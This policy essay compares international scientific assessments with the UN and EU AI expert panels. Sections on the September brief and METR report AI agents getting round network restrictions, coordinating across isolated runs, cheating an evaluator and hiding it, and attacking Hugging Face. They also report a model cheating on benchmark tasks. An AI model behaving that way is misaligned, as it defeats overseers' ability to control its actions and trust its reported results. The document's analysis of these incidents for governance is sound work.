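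Its governing board had 60 seats, 30 for governments and 30 for what the organisers called civil society, which included farmers' and consumers' groups, companies and international organisations. Greenpeace and the agrochemical company Syngenta took part. The board chose about 400 experts, who wrote in a personal capacity. Anyone could comment on the drafts online. Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, directed the work.

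The question was also broader than in most technology assessments. As IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* explains, the experts considered how agricultural knowledge could reduce hunger and poverty, improve rural life and protect the environment. By that standard, a seed that raised yields could still fall short if small farmers could not afford it. The board also decided that published science was too narrow a basis, so it asked the experts to use the knowledge of farmers and other local people as well. Traditional knowledge became one of the eight themes of the final synthesis.

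They wrote a global report and five regional ones, and many of their findings depended on place. They reported that GM crops raised yields by 10% to 33% in some places and lowered them in others. They also found that moderate warming could slightly help crops in cooler regions but would probably harm them nearer the equator. They offered options without ranking them, because a farmers' group and a finance ministry have different powers and priorities.

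Adam (2008) reported in The Guardian that Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF had resigned before the assessment was finished, after a draft highlighted the risks of GM crops. Syngenta complained that extreme views from civil society had taken over the debate, according to *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*, a catalogue entry by the biodiversity panel IPBES. A Nature editorial, *Deserting the hungry?* (2008), argued that the companies were wrong to leave and pointed out that most agricultural scientists already accepted that biotechnology could not end hunger by itself.

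Then the governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008. The United States and Australia objected to a passage on whether GM food was safe, and the meeting moved on by adding a footnote with their reservations, according to *Reinventing agriculture*, a news report carried by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch. Fifty-eight governments approved the executive summary. Australia, Canada and the United States welcomed the assessment but did not fully approve the summary. A lead author writing for IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy, counted Britain among the governments holding out, but the published version lists it as approving, so it seems to have changed its position. The same author noted that the drafters had made many changes to win those governments over.

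It is hard to say how much the assessment influenced policy. The biodiversity panel's catalogue lists no independent review of the assessment's effects, and suggests that the reservations of three leading agricultural producers may have weakened its influence. Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report*, from a website that promotes the assessment, concedes that the late withdrawals made it harder to spread the findings and get some governments to accept them. The assessment was never repeated, so no second edition could correct mistakes or win back those who had left. Some of its experience carried over to the biodiversity panel, because Watson later chaired it.

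Legitimacy is one of Cash and colleagues' three tests. The mixed board made the assessment more legitimate to small farmers' groups and less legitimate to the companies and exporting countries. That may have been unavoidable, because the participants disagreed about what farming is for, and no procedure would have made Greenpeace and Monsanto agree on that.

A similar walkout would do more damage to an assessment of AI. The agricultural experts could carry on without the companies because most of their data came from governments, public research centres and scientific journals. An AI panel depends on companies for usage records and access to models. That is a reason to set out in writing what the companies will supply, so that a company that dislikes a draft cannot withdraw its evidence.

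### Knowledge that no journal has published

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, has made local knowledge a regular part of its work. A fishing community, for example, may have watched a coast for generations before scientists began keeping records there. In 2017 the panel's member governments adopted a common approach to indigenous and local knowledge. Authors hold workshops with indigenous and community representatives while planning a report and again when they have a draft, and invite communities to send in material.

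Critics object that scientists still run the process. Authors decide what to take from a workshop, then fit it into chapters built around published studies, where a practice can appear without the context needed to understand it. A few invited representatives also cannot speak for all the world's indigenous peoples. These criticisms are fair, but leaving the communities out would do little to solve these problems.

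AI is too new for anyone to have generations of experience with it, but people who use it at work soon learn things its developers do not know. The Thai nurses knew which rooms were too dark and how long patients had been queuing. Some said that doctors dismissed their readings of eye photographs, and hoped the AI's results would back them up, a use that an accuracy test would not reveal. A nurse's account can show where a system is likely to fail, though it cannot establish how accurate the system is. An assessment body could collect such accounts through workshops or through field studies like Google's.

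### One finding or several

A global finding such as "AI can detect diabetic eye disease as well as specialists do" may not hold in a country's own clinics, and a health ministry with two or three people working on technology lacks the experts to check. Such a ministry might still prefer a single global finding, because it is short and an official can quote it in a budget meeting.

Reporting findings by context leaves more of that work to the panel. The agricultural assessment reported its findings by region, which took hundreds of authors and produced six reports, too many for a small ministry to read. Region is also a poor guide to whether an AI tool will work. The Aravind sites and the house-to-house survey were both in India. A rural clinic in Kenya may have more in common with one in Tamil Nadu than with a private hospital in Nairobi.

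It would be better to sort findings by the conditions that change the result. With the IPCC's confidence terms, the finding on eye disease might read:

> In clinics with trained staff and suitable cameras, AI detects most severe diabetic eye disease (high confidence). About half of its positive results are correct where 4% of patients have severe disease, and a smaller share where the disease is rarer. The system may reject a fifth of photographs. No study cited here measured how many patients kept their sight.

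This takes four sentences instead of one, but an official without medical training could use it to ask how common the disease is locally, who will deal with rejected photographs and whether patients can reach treatment. The panel could do the same for its economic findings by naming the country and the kind of worker each time, which would add only a few words.

Some questions will still need a local test. In India, Kaur, Kumar and colleagues invited five companies to try their eye-disease algorithms on images from low-cost cameras before public clinics adopted one. A ministry could run a similar test on a small scale. If 4% of patients have severe disease, 1,000 photographs will include only about 40 severe cases, too few to measure the detection rate precisely. But 1,000 photographs would be enough to show that the system rejects a fifth of them. The ministry could therefore take the detection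 rate from the panel's review of large studies and have its own staff check for practical problems, such as rejected photographs, in its clinics.

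## Keeping up with the technology

A health ministry may spend six months testing an AI tool in its clinics, only for the developer to replace the model before the test ends. An international assessment usually takes more than six months to write, and governments cite it for years afterwards.

### How much changes during one assessment

The United Nations preliminary report cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, that length would double about 10 times at the slower rate (72 ÷ 7) and 18 times at the faster one (72 ÷ 4). Ten doublings would turn a one-hour task into six months of full-time work. Eighteen would turn it into more than a century of work, which is a reason not to extend the trend that far.

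The table makes the same calculation for other assessments, using the Council on Foreign Relations' figure of three years for the biodiversity panel, IPBES.

| Assessment | Time | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC cycle | 6 years | 10 to 18 |
| IPBES cycle | 3 years | 5 to 9 |
| Safety Report, from one full edition to the next | 13 months | 2 to 3 |
| UN Panel's yearly report | 12 months | 2 to 3 |
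| UN Panel's preliminary report | 3 months | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| UN Panel's first thematic brief | 2 months | 0.3 to 0.5 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 197 days over the whole record but 131 days for models released since 2023, which is close to the faster rate. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the recent pace at a tenfold increase a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for a doubling every seven months. It also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because the share of computing power that developers use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has been growing and cannot keep growing for long. Even at the slower rate, a six-year cycle would be useless for a chapter on what AI can do.

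METR has since had trouble measuring the newest models. It added longer tasks in January, but its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the result at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so a panel that had adopted this measure in January would have needed a new one by the summer.

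The measure also leaves out most of what governments want to know. Its hours are the time a person would need for tasks that an agent completes only about half the time. Few of the tasks are very long, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that the human times for those are often guesses. Poleg notes in *The Task Horizon* that the measure covers the tasks METR evaluated, not every real job. An agent that can do twice as much programming may be no better at reading a dark photograph of a retina, and employers may not have found a use for it yet.

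### Reports in months

The UN Panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings. That was fast enough to keep the section on capabilities reasonably current when it was published. The members promised to update the report during the year, and left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards.

The Safety Report's team publishes short Key Updates between full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management, and the next full edition followed in February 2026. An update can be short because the previous full edition has already explained the background and weighed the older evidence. Key Updates work best for subjects that produce new evidence quickly, and both 2025 updates were mainly about AI models and how to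 make them safe.

### The September brief

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July 2026. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The UN Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

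*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN Panel's web page presenting the brief, reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps. METR investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

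The panel concluded that training can produce agents whose goals conflict with what people intended, and that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. Stopping this incident therefore does not prove that people could stop a more capable system. The panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

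In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the members define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. They treat the incident as evidence that the mechanisms exist, then discuss separately how the same mechanisms might work in more capable agents. They give no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and add that this uncertainty is not evidence of safety. In the terms health agencies use, they identify a hazard and state that nobody can yet estimate the risk.

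The press release doesn't draw that distinction carefully enough. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping claim to base on events at two companies, even with wider research behind it. Many journalists and officials will have read only the press release.

The brief came out as an "advance unedited version", and neither the web page nor the press release mentions any review by outside experts. The Council on Foreign Relations had noted in June that thematic briefs would face less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel plans to post corrected versions at the same address and keep earlier ones available, so readers can see what has changed.

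Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) responded critically two weeks later in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do. In their account, the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforced its rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would rather hold companies liable for such failures than look for a technical fix, and they point out that liability does not depend on anyone's view of the risk of human extinction.

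The critics are right about some of the wording. The panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "try" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all", which attributes a motive. Their criticism about blame is weaker. In the same explanation, the panel traces the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment, and in its press release it calls neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The brief also discusses liability, including how hard it is to decide what counts as reasonable care. A court would have to decide that too, and would need technical evidence about what a careful developer could have done.

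Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel chose this incident. In July its members had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for briefs. Two weeks later the break-in became public, and the panel covered it first. That was reasonable, since governments wanted an account of it, but a panel that responds to events will tend to cover sudden failures before gradual harms, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

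### What speed costs

The IPCC's special report on cities has 24 weeks of outside review. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete roughly doubles by METR's measure, so a panel on AI that allowed as long for review would publish a more outdated report. But skipping review lets errors through. The preliminary report cites an evaluation of laptops in Peru as evidence for AI tools in schools, and attributes a growth forecast for the whole economy to AI alone. An education researcher and an economist could probably have caught both errors in an afternoon.

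A two-week review by a few specialists for each section would therefore remove many of the worst mistakes. It would not catch everything, since the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers remained after several longer rounds. It would also favour people who can drop other work at short notice. The complaint that a faster IPCC timetable shuts out researchers in developing countries would apply even more strongly to a two-week deadline. Most of those who respond would come from large institutions and read English comfortably.

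Translation is under the same pressure. Officials who rely on the translated executive summary of the preliminary report will miss the qualifications that appear only in the body. Each late correction to a report produced quickly also means rechecking the other language versions.

### Slow evidence in a yearly report

A yearly report has another disadvantage for health, labour and development, because these fields produce evidence much more slowly than AI evaluators do:

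| Kind of evidence | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | METR's existing tasks, run on a new model | Usually days or weeks |
| Clinical trial | The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden | Almost five years, from the first women enrolled in April 2021 to the main result in early 2026 |
| Labour-force series | Payroll records of young American workers | 43 months of data since ChatGPT's release, with the cause still unsettled |
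| Development evaluation | Laptops for schoolchildren in Peru | 15 months of use before researchers measured the effect; a working paper in 2012 and a journal article in 2017 |

These examples are not averages, and each kind of evidence can take more or less time. Even capability tests take months if someone first has to write new tasks, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. A clinical trial can be quick if the outcome comes soon. The researchers who tested dexamethasone in 2020 needed to know only who had died within 28 days. But it takes years to find out whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths from breast cancer, or whether people who missed a first job at 22 have recovered by 30.

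While the MASAI trial was running, a yearly panel could have published four reports without its main result. Each could have included new test scores for that year's models. The reports could have emphasised test scores even if the panel's members had no bias towards computer science, because those scores would be most of the new material available to them.

The preliminary report shows the effect in its list of seven subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the environment and whether governance instruments work. All seven concern what AI does in the world rather than how well models score on tests. This partly reflects the panel's membership, but even a panel of labour economists would have had only a few years of data.

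Slow studies also look out of date by the time they are published, as the Kenyan trial of AI support in clinics did. Their results are still worth keeping, because findings about people, such as how often clinicians ignore an alert, usually stay valid longer than findings about models. A yearly report could keep including these findings and note which parts a newer model might change.

### Acting before the evidence is in

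Governments that wait for better studies may act too late, which is one side of the evidence dilemma. The UN Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". There are at least three ways to reduce it, and each works better for some decisions than for others.

The simplest approach is to act on provisional findings and revise the decision later. This suits measures that are easy to reverse. For example, a government that requires hospitals to record errors involving chatbots can drop the requirement if it finds hardly any after two years. Revision is harder once companies have built factories or courts have decided cases under the first rule. The first version of a finding also tends to spread further than its correction, so a panel that revises a provisional finding should tell the governments that used it, as well as publishing the correction.

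Governments can also agree in advance what they will do if a test gives a certain result. AI companies already do something similar. The UN Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but that they define these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. An assessment body could state which results would be a meaningful warning and let governments choose the response, which would keep its work policy-relevant but not prescriptive.

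Triggers save time because governments have the political argument before the emergency, but they need a test that still works when a model reaches the threshold. Suppose governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model with a METR score above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below the limit at 11 hours and well above it at 71 or 270, so OpenAI and its critics could have disagreed over which figure to use. Governments would have to decide beforehand how to score cheating and what to do if a test gives no usable result. Treating a failed measurement as a warning would be the cautious choice, though it would sometimes penalise a developer because the evaluator lacked suitable tasks.

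The remaining option is to make companies supply data, so that the panel gets evidence sooner. The September brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on METR's investigation. Hugging Face, the victim, reported the break-in first. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the panel might have had nothing to assess. Its members note in the brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for collecting reports in one place.

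Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and a scientific panel can alert the EU regulator to dangers. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain public databases of AI incidents. But there is no common standard for sharing records of how people use AI while protecting their privacy, and when anyone can download a model, its developer often cannot see how people use it. The UN Panel has no power to demand data, so governments would have to pass laws that require data sharing.

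Usage records could also speed up research on health and jobs. If auditors could follow what people did after asking a chatbot about chest pain, they could find the most dangerous answers without waiting for a separate trial. They would still need a comparison group to know whether those people would have done better without the chatbot.

### Effects that can wait

Some effects of AI may appear slowly enough for a slow assessment process to track. The UN Panel points out that electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Computers followed a similar path. In the 1980s, a panel could have correctly reported that computers had not yet raised measured productivity, but governments would have been wrong to conclude that computers did not matter. Annual reports on a change that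 takes 20 years mostly describe noise.

The usual reply, that AI is spreading much faster, is true of sign-ups, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. But reorganising a hospital or an insurance company around a chatbot takes years. The Danish research found that employers had already rearranged tasks, while average earnings and hours had not changed.

Even when an effect is slow, a government cannot always wait for the final estimate before it acts. Students choose courses years before they look for work, and a young person who misses out on an entry-level job may never catch up. A full review of AI and productivity every four or five years can still be enough, provided that someone tracks a few early signs in between, such as how many firms have stopped hiring trainees.

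One body could work to both timetables. The United Nations allows the panel to brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, which would suit updates on capabilities and incidents. Each yearly report could then cover one slower subject in depth, with specialists from that field and a proper outside review, and return to it a few years later. This would achieve some of what Pouget and colleagues wanted from two separate reports. It would also give trial researchers and labour economists a date to aim for, several years ahead.

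## What makes governments act on an assessment

Governments can have an accurate, up-to-date assessment and still not act on it. Their response depends partly on whether somebody with the power to act is expecting the findings. The ozone treaty has a procedure for turning findings into rules, while the UN Panel presents its work to a two-day meeting that has no power to make rules.

### From a chlorine level to a ban

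In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. These gases, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. The treaty's members must review its limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. The reports now cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of losing it, and the technology and cost of alternatives.

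The first panels reported in 1989. The scientists found that even if every country complied with the treaty's 50% cut, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the following century, from about 3 parts per billion. The Antarctic ozone hole had opened when the level was about 2. Closing it would require ending CFC emissions completely. A separate panel on technology concluded that users could give up nearly all CFCs by 2000. In London in June 1990, the treaty's members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

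The new limit bound every member from March 1991, without any country having to ratify it. Members can tighten the limit on a chemical already on the treaty's list through an "adjustment", which they can pass by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The solvent methyl chloroform, which members added at the same London meeting, came under control only when the amendment took effect in August 1992.

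Ozone was an easier problem than AI because few companies made CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. But governments signed the treaty before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. They began with a weak rule and a quick way to strengthen it. The treaty is probably the best example of acting on provisional evidence and revising later.

### Climate: a treaty without the same procedure

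The IPCC finished its first report in August 1990, and in December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty. Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Bremer and Wagner say the report played a decisive role in creating the convention, and that the IPCC's fifth assessment triggered the Paris Agreement of 2015.

The climate convention has a standing body that considers IPCC reports, but no equivalent of the ozone treaty's adjustments. It set no binding limits on emissions in 1992, and because its members have never agreed on a voting rule, they decide almost everything by consensus. A stronger IPCC finding therefore changes no country's obligations until nearly every government consents. The economic stakes are also much larger than they were for CFCs.

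Emissions have kept rising through six assessments, and some IPCC authors have lost patience. In *The tragedy of climate change science* (2022), Glavovic, Smith and White argued that society had broken its contract with science, under which researchers supply the knowledge and governments act on it. They proposed that scientists stop producing climate change assessments until governments acted.

Other researchers replied that the contract was under renegotiation and that the IPCC should draw more on the social sciences and humanities. Bremer and Wagner add that nobody can fairly blame the IPCC for governments' inaction. These replies are more convincing than the case for a strike, because a strike would put pressure only on governments that want the reports, and the United States has already left the IPCC by choice. But more social science would not fix a decision-making rule that lets a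 few governments hold up the rest.

Some countries have acted on IPCC findings without waiting for others. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Britain already had a climate law with an adjustable target and a committee of experts to advise on it. The government asked the committee what the report meant for Britain, the committee recommended net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that the legal target in June 2019. This took less than nine months because the law specified who should give advice and which target to change.

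### The first Global Dialogue

The UN Panel presented its preliminary report to the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

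Yoshua Bengio told the delegates that the report made no policy recommendations and that making them was the delegates' job. According to Tanner and colleagues, he and Maria Ressa believed that recommendations would politicise the evidence. Their speeches were much less restrained. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript, Bengio calls the current path "seriously dangerous" and says that governments "need to wake up", while Ressa urges ministers not to wait for certainty. Neither endorsed a particular law, but a government that wants to dismiss the panel as an advocacy group could quote them.

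The presentation corrected one omission from the executive summary when Loreto Bravo, who spoke for the working group on the economy, warned delegates that most of the economic evidence came from advanced economies.

Governments then had three minutes each to speak, or five for national leaders, before the organisers cut off the microphone. Of the first six leaders to speak, only Luc Frieden, the prime minister of Luxembourg, mentioned the report, which he called useful. The others mostly described national programmes and principles. The president of Estonia talked about AI in schools, and the vice-president of El Salvador about his country's new AI agency. The report had been out for only five days, so many of the speeches were probably written without it.

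The Dialogue produced no negotiated text. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September that listed four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these are:

- AI holds promise for development, provided countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
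- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A minister could have agreed with all four areas without reading the panel's report. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request from civil society groups for the summary to include bans on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and AI that makes weapons of mass destruction more dangerous, none of which is among the four areas. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

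Participants wanted different things, which is part of the difficulty. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said at the closing session that the gap was no longer one of principles but "of practical mechanisms", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

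The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder than the first co-chairs'. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must also hold consultations at which governments agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Governments will therefore have to negotiate at least a short text, and the UN Panel's next annual report should be available to inform it. The first co-chairs acknowledged that countries still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance, so the common understandings may be very general.

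### Is the lack of a treaty fatal?

Several leaders in Geneva wanted binding rules. The prime minister of Eswatini said that voluntary principles were important "but they are not enough", and the president of Georgia called for a "robust international legal architecture". In their view, a panel that reports to a forum without powers can at best improve discussion. Experts who met in July under the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies had similar doubts, and some told Tanner and colleagues that the Dialogue had been abstract and the way forward was unclear.

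Others see the separation as useful. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises an arrangement in which the panel supplies a common set of facts and the Dialogue gives every country a place to discuss them. Dickinson's UN News article *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". That role makes it easier for governments with very different policies to accept the panel.

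Keeping the science away from negotiations also protects its content. The climate talks gave governments a reason to delete the IPCC's emissions figures in 2014, but no government has a comparable reason to fight over a sentence about AI, since no obligation depends on it. If an AI treaty ever set limits based on the panel's findings, panel members would face considerably more pressure.

The history of climate policy suggests that an assessment can come before a treaty. When the IPCC issued its first report in August 1990, there was no climate treaty, but governments began negotiating one within four months. Nothing similar has happened since the UN Panel reported. The closest step is a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that 20 other countries have signed it and the European Union backs it,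 but that the United States opposes international regulation. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Either body could use the panel's findings on dangerous capabilities, though probably not its findings on jobs or schools.

Governments could also agree on a response without a treaty. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* points to the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which places areas on a five-level scale of hunger. When an area crosses a set level, aid organisations can step in. Nobody is legally bound to send food, but donors and agencies already know what each level means. AI has no such scale yet, and METR's trouble scoring recent models shows how hard it would be to build one.

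### The EU panel that can raise an alarm

The European Union's AI Act ties expert advice directly to enforcement. It set up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI. The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel, and Bengio is a member. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, which the UN does not do for its own panel.

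The EU panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. The experts have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it.
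2. At least a simple majority of the panel votes for the alert, which would take 31 of 60 members.
3. The panel sends the AI Office the relevant facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
4. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which places extra duties on the developer.

An alert needs a majority because it could have serious consequences for a company, according to the regulation that sets out the procedure, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Under Article 90 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to. The experts can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. This weaker option needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office can refuse the request.

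The EU panel does not appear to have sent a qualified alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that after a special meeting on 9 October about AI systems escaping human control, panel members supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed.

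The power to issue alerts could still be useful, even though the experts issued none about these incidents. The AI Office already knew about them from the news, so an alert would have added little. An alert would matter more if the experts noticed a danger that the Office had missed or did not want to pursue. The Commission could ignore such an alert, but it would know that most of its own scientists disagreed.

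Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025 until its full powers over general-purpose AI took effect a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the experts until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

Enforcement also has limits. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began on 2 August. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating both companies, but that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to go beyond requests for information and, if necessary, evaluate models, impose fines and take products off the market. The signatories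 also object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The arrangement also covers only part of what the UN Panel studies. The EU panel has begun work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot could in principle count as a systemic risk, because the Act's definition includes harm to public health. A fall in hiring or a bad translation of a prescription would be much harder to fit into that definition.

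### Traces in law

The Safety Report may have influenced legislation in at least two places. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced AI to report serious safety incidents. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the July meeting, the law draws on the Safety Report and on the state's own report on frontier AI. Participants at the meeting also said that the Safety Report's main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law.

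This evidence is second-hand, since the meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous and the summary quotes no passage from either law. The shared categories could also come from a common source. The Californian case is more plausible because the state commissioned its own expert report before passing the law. Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the interim Safety Report, was also a lead writer of the Californian report. Local experts could turn international findings into advice for a particular legislature, as Britain's climate committee does.

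No law or official decision appears to be based on the UN Panel's preliminary report so far. That is not surprising after five months, and the negotiations of 2027 will be a fairer test of whether governments act on it.

### Who could act on three findings

The UN Panel reports to diplomats and to ministers who mostly work on technology. Germany sent its digital minister to Geneva, Chile its science minister and Russia a deputy minister for digital development. Few of these officials can change how a hospital buys software or how a labour ministry spends its budget. The table lists one finding each from health, labour and development, and who could use it.

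| Finding | Who could act | Instrument | What the finding lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness | A medical regulator, or another agency that a government makes responsible for health chatbots | Independent audits after release | A threshold: how much dangerous advice is too much |
| Young Americans' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs | The US Congress, with the Department of Labor | Subsidies or apprenticeships for first jobs | A cost for each extra job, and evidence from other populations |
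| Machine translation involving Tigrinya has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" | Health ministries in Ethiopia and Eritrea, and the donors that fund them | A rule that suppliers must test software in local languages before a clinic buys it | An error rate for each system, and the cost of a human interpreter |

The health finding shows how many people may be at risk, but it gives a regulator no reason to treat one chatbot differently from another. Suppose auditors read 1,000 health conversations and find dangerous advice in 20. To decide whether that 2% justifies acting, the regulator would need to know how often a telephone nurse makes similar mistakes, and whether the people who got bad advice would otherwise have seen a doctor. An assessment body could gather those comparisons and let the regulator decide how much dangerous advice to allow. The ozone scientists similarly reported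 the chlorine level at which the ozone hole had opened, and governments then chose the year for the ban.

The labour finding gives an American percentage, but a government budgeting for a hiring subsidy needs to know how much each extra job would cost. Imagine that a government pays employers $5,000 for each young person they hire, and they hire 100. If 80 of those would have got the job anyway, the programme has spent $500,000 on 20 extra jobs, or $25,000 each. Payroll data on exposed occupations cannot show how many hires would have happened anyway, but labour economists have many evaluations of earlier hiring subsidies that can. A panel could present those studies alongside the employment figures without recommending a subsidy. It should also warn governments elsewhere against using the American percentage.

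For Tigrinya, the most useful next step would be for a health ministry to have bilingual nurses check a few hundred translated instructions from each available product and count the errors that could injure someone. The ministry could then weigh the safest product against the cost of keeping an interpreter on call. A ministry in a poor country has little influence over a large developer, but a donor that pays for software in 20 countries has more. The World Bank, for example, could make local-language testing a condition of its health loans.

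The UN Panel could state, next to each major finding, which kind of authority can use it and which figure is missing. This would not break the rule against prescribing policy, because the Panel would name the office that sets a limit without choosing the limit itself. The Panel could also present findings where those authorities already meet. Health ministers gather at the World Health Assembly each May, and governments, employers and unions gather at the ILO's conference each June, so both meetings should take place within weeks after the second Dialogue.

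UN agencies would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. At the Geneva meeting, UNESCO's Maria Gabriel reported that only 87 of the UN system's 623 projects to build countries' capacity in AI involved more than one agency. Acting on the Tigrinya finding would require at least two, since the WHO knows which mistranslations could kill a patient and the ITU works with the companies that make the software.
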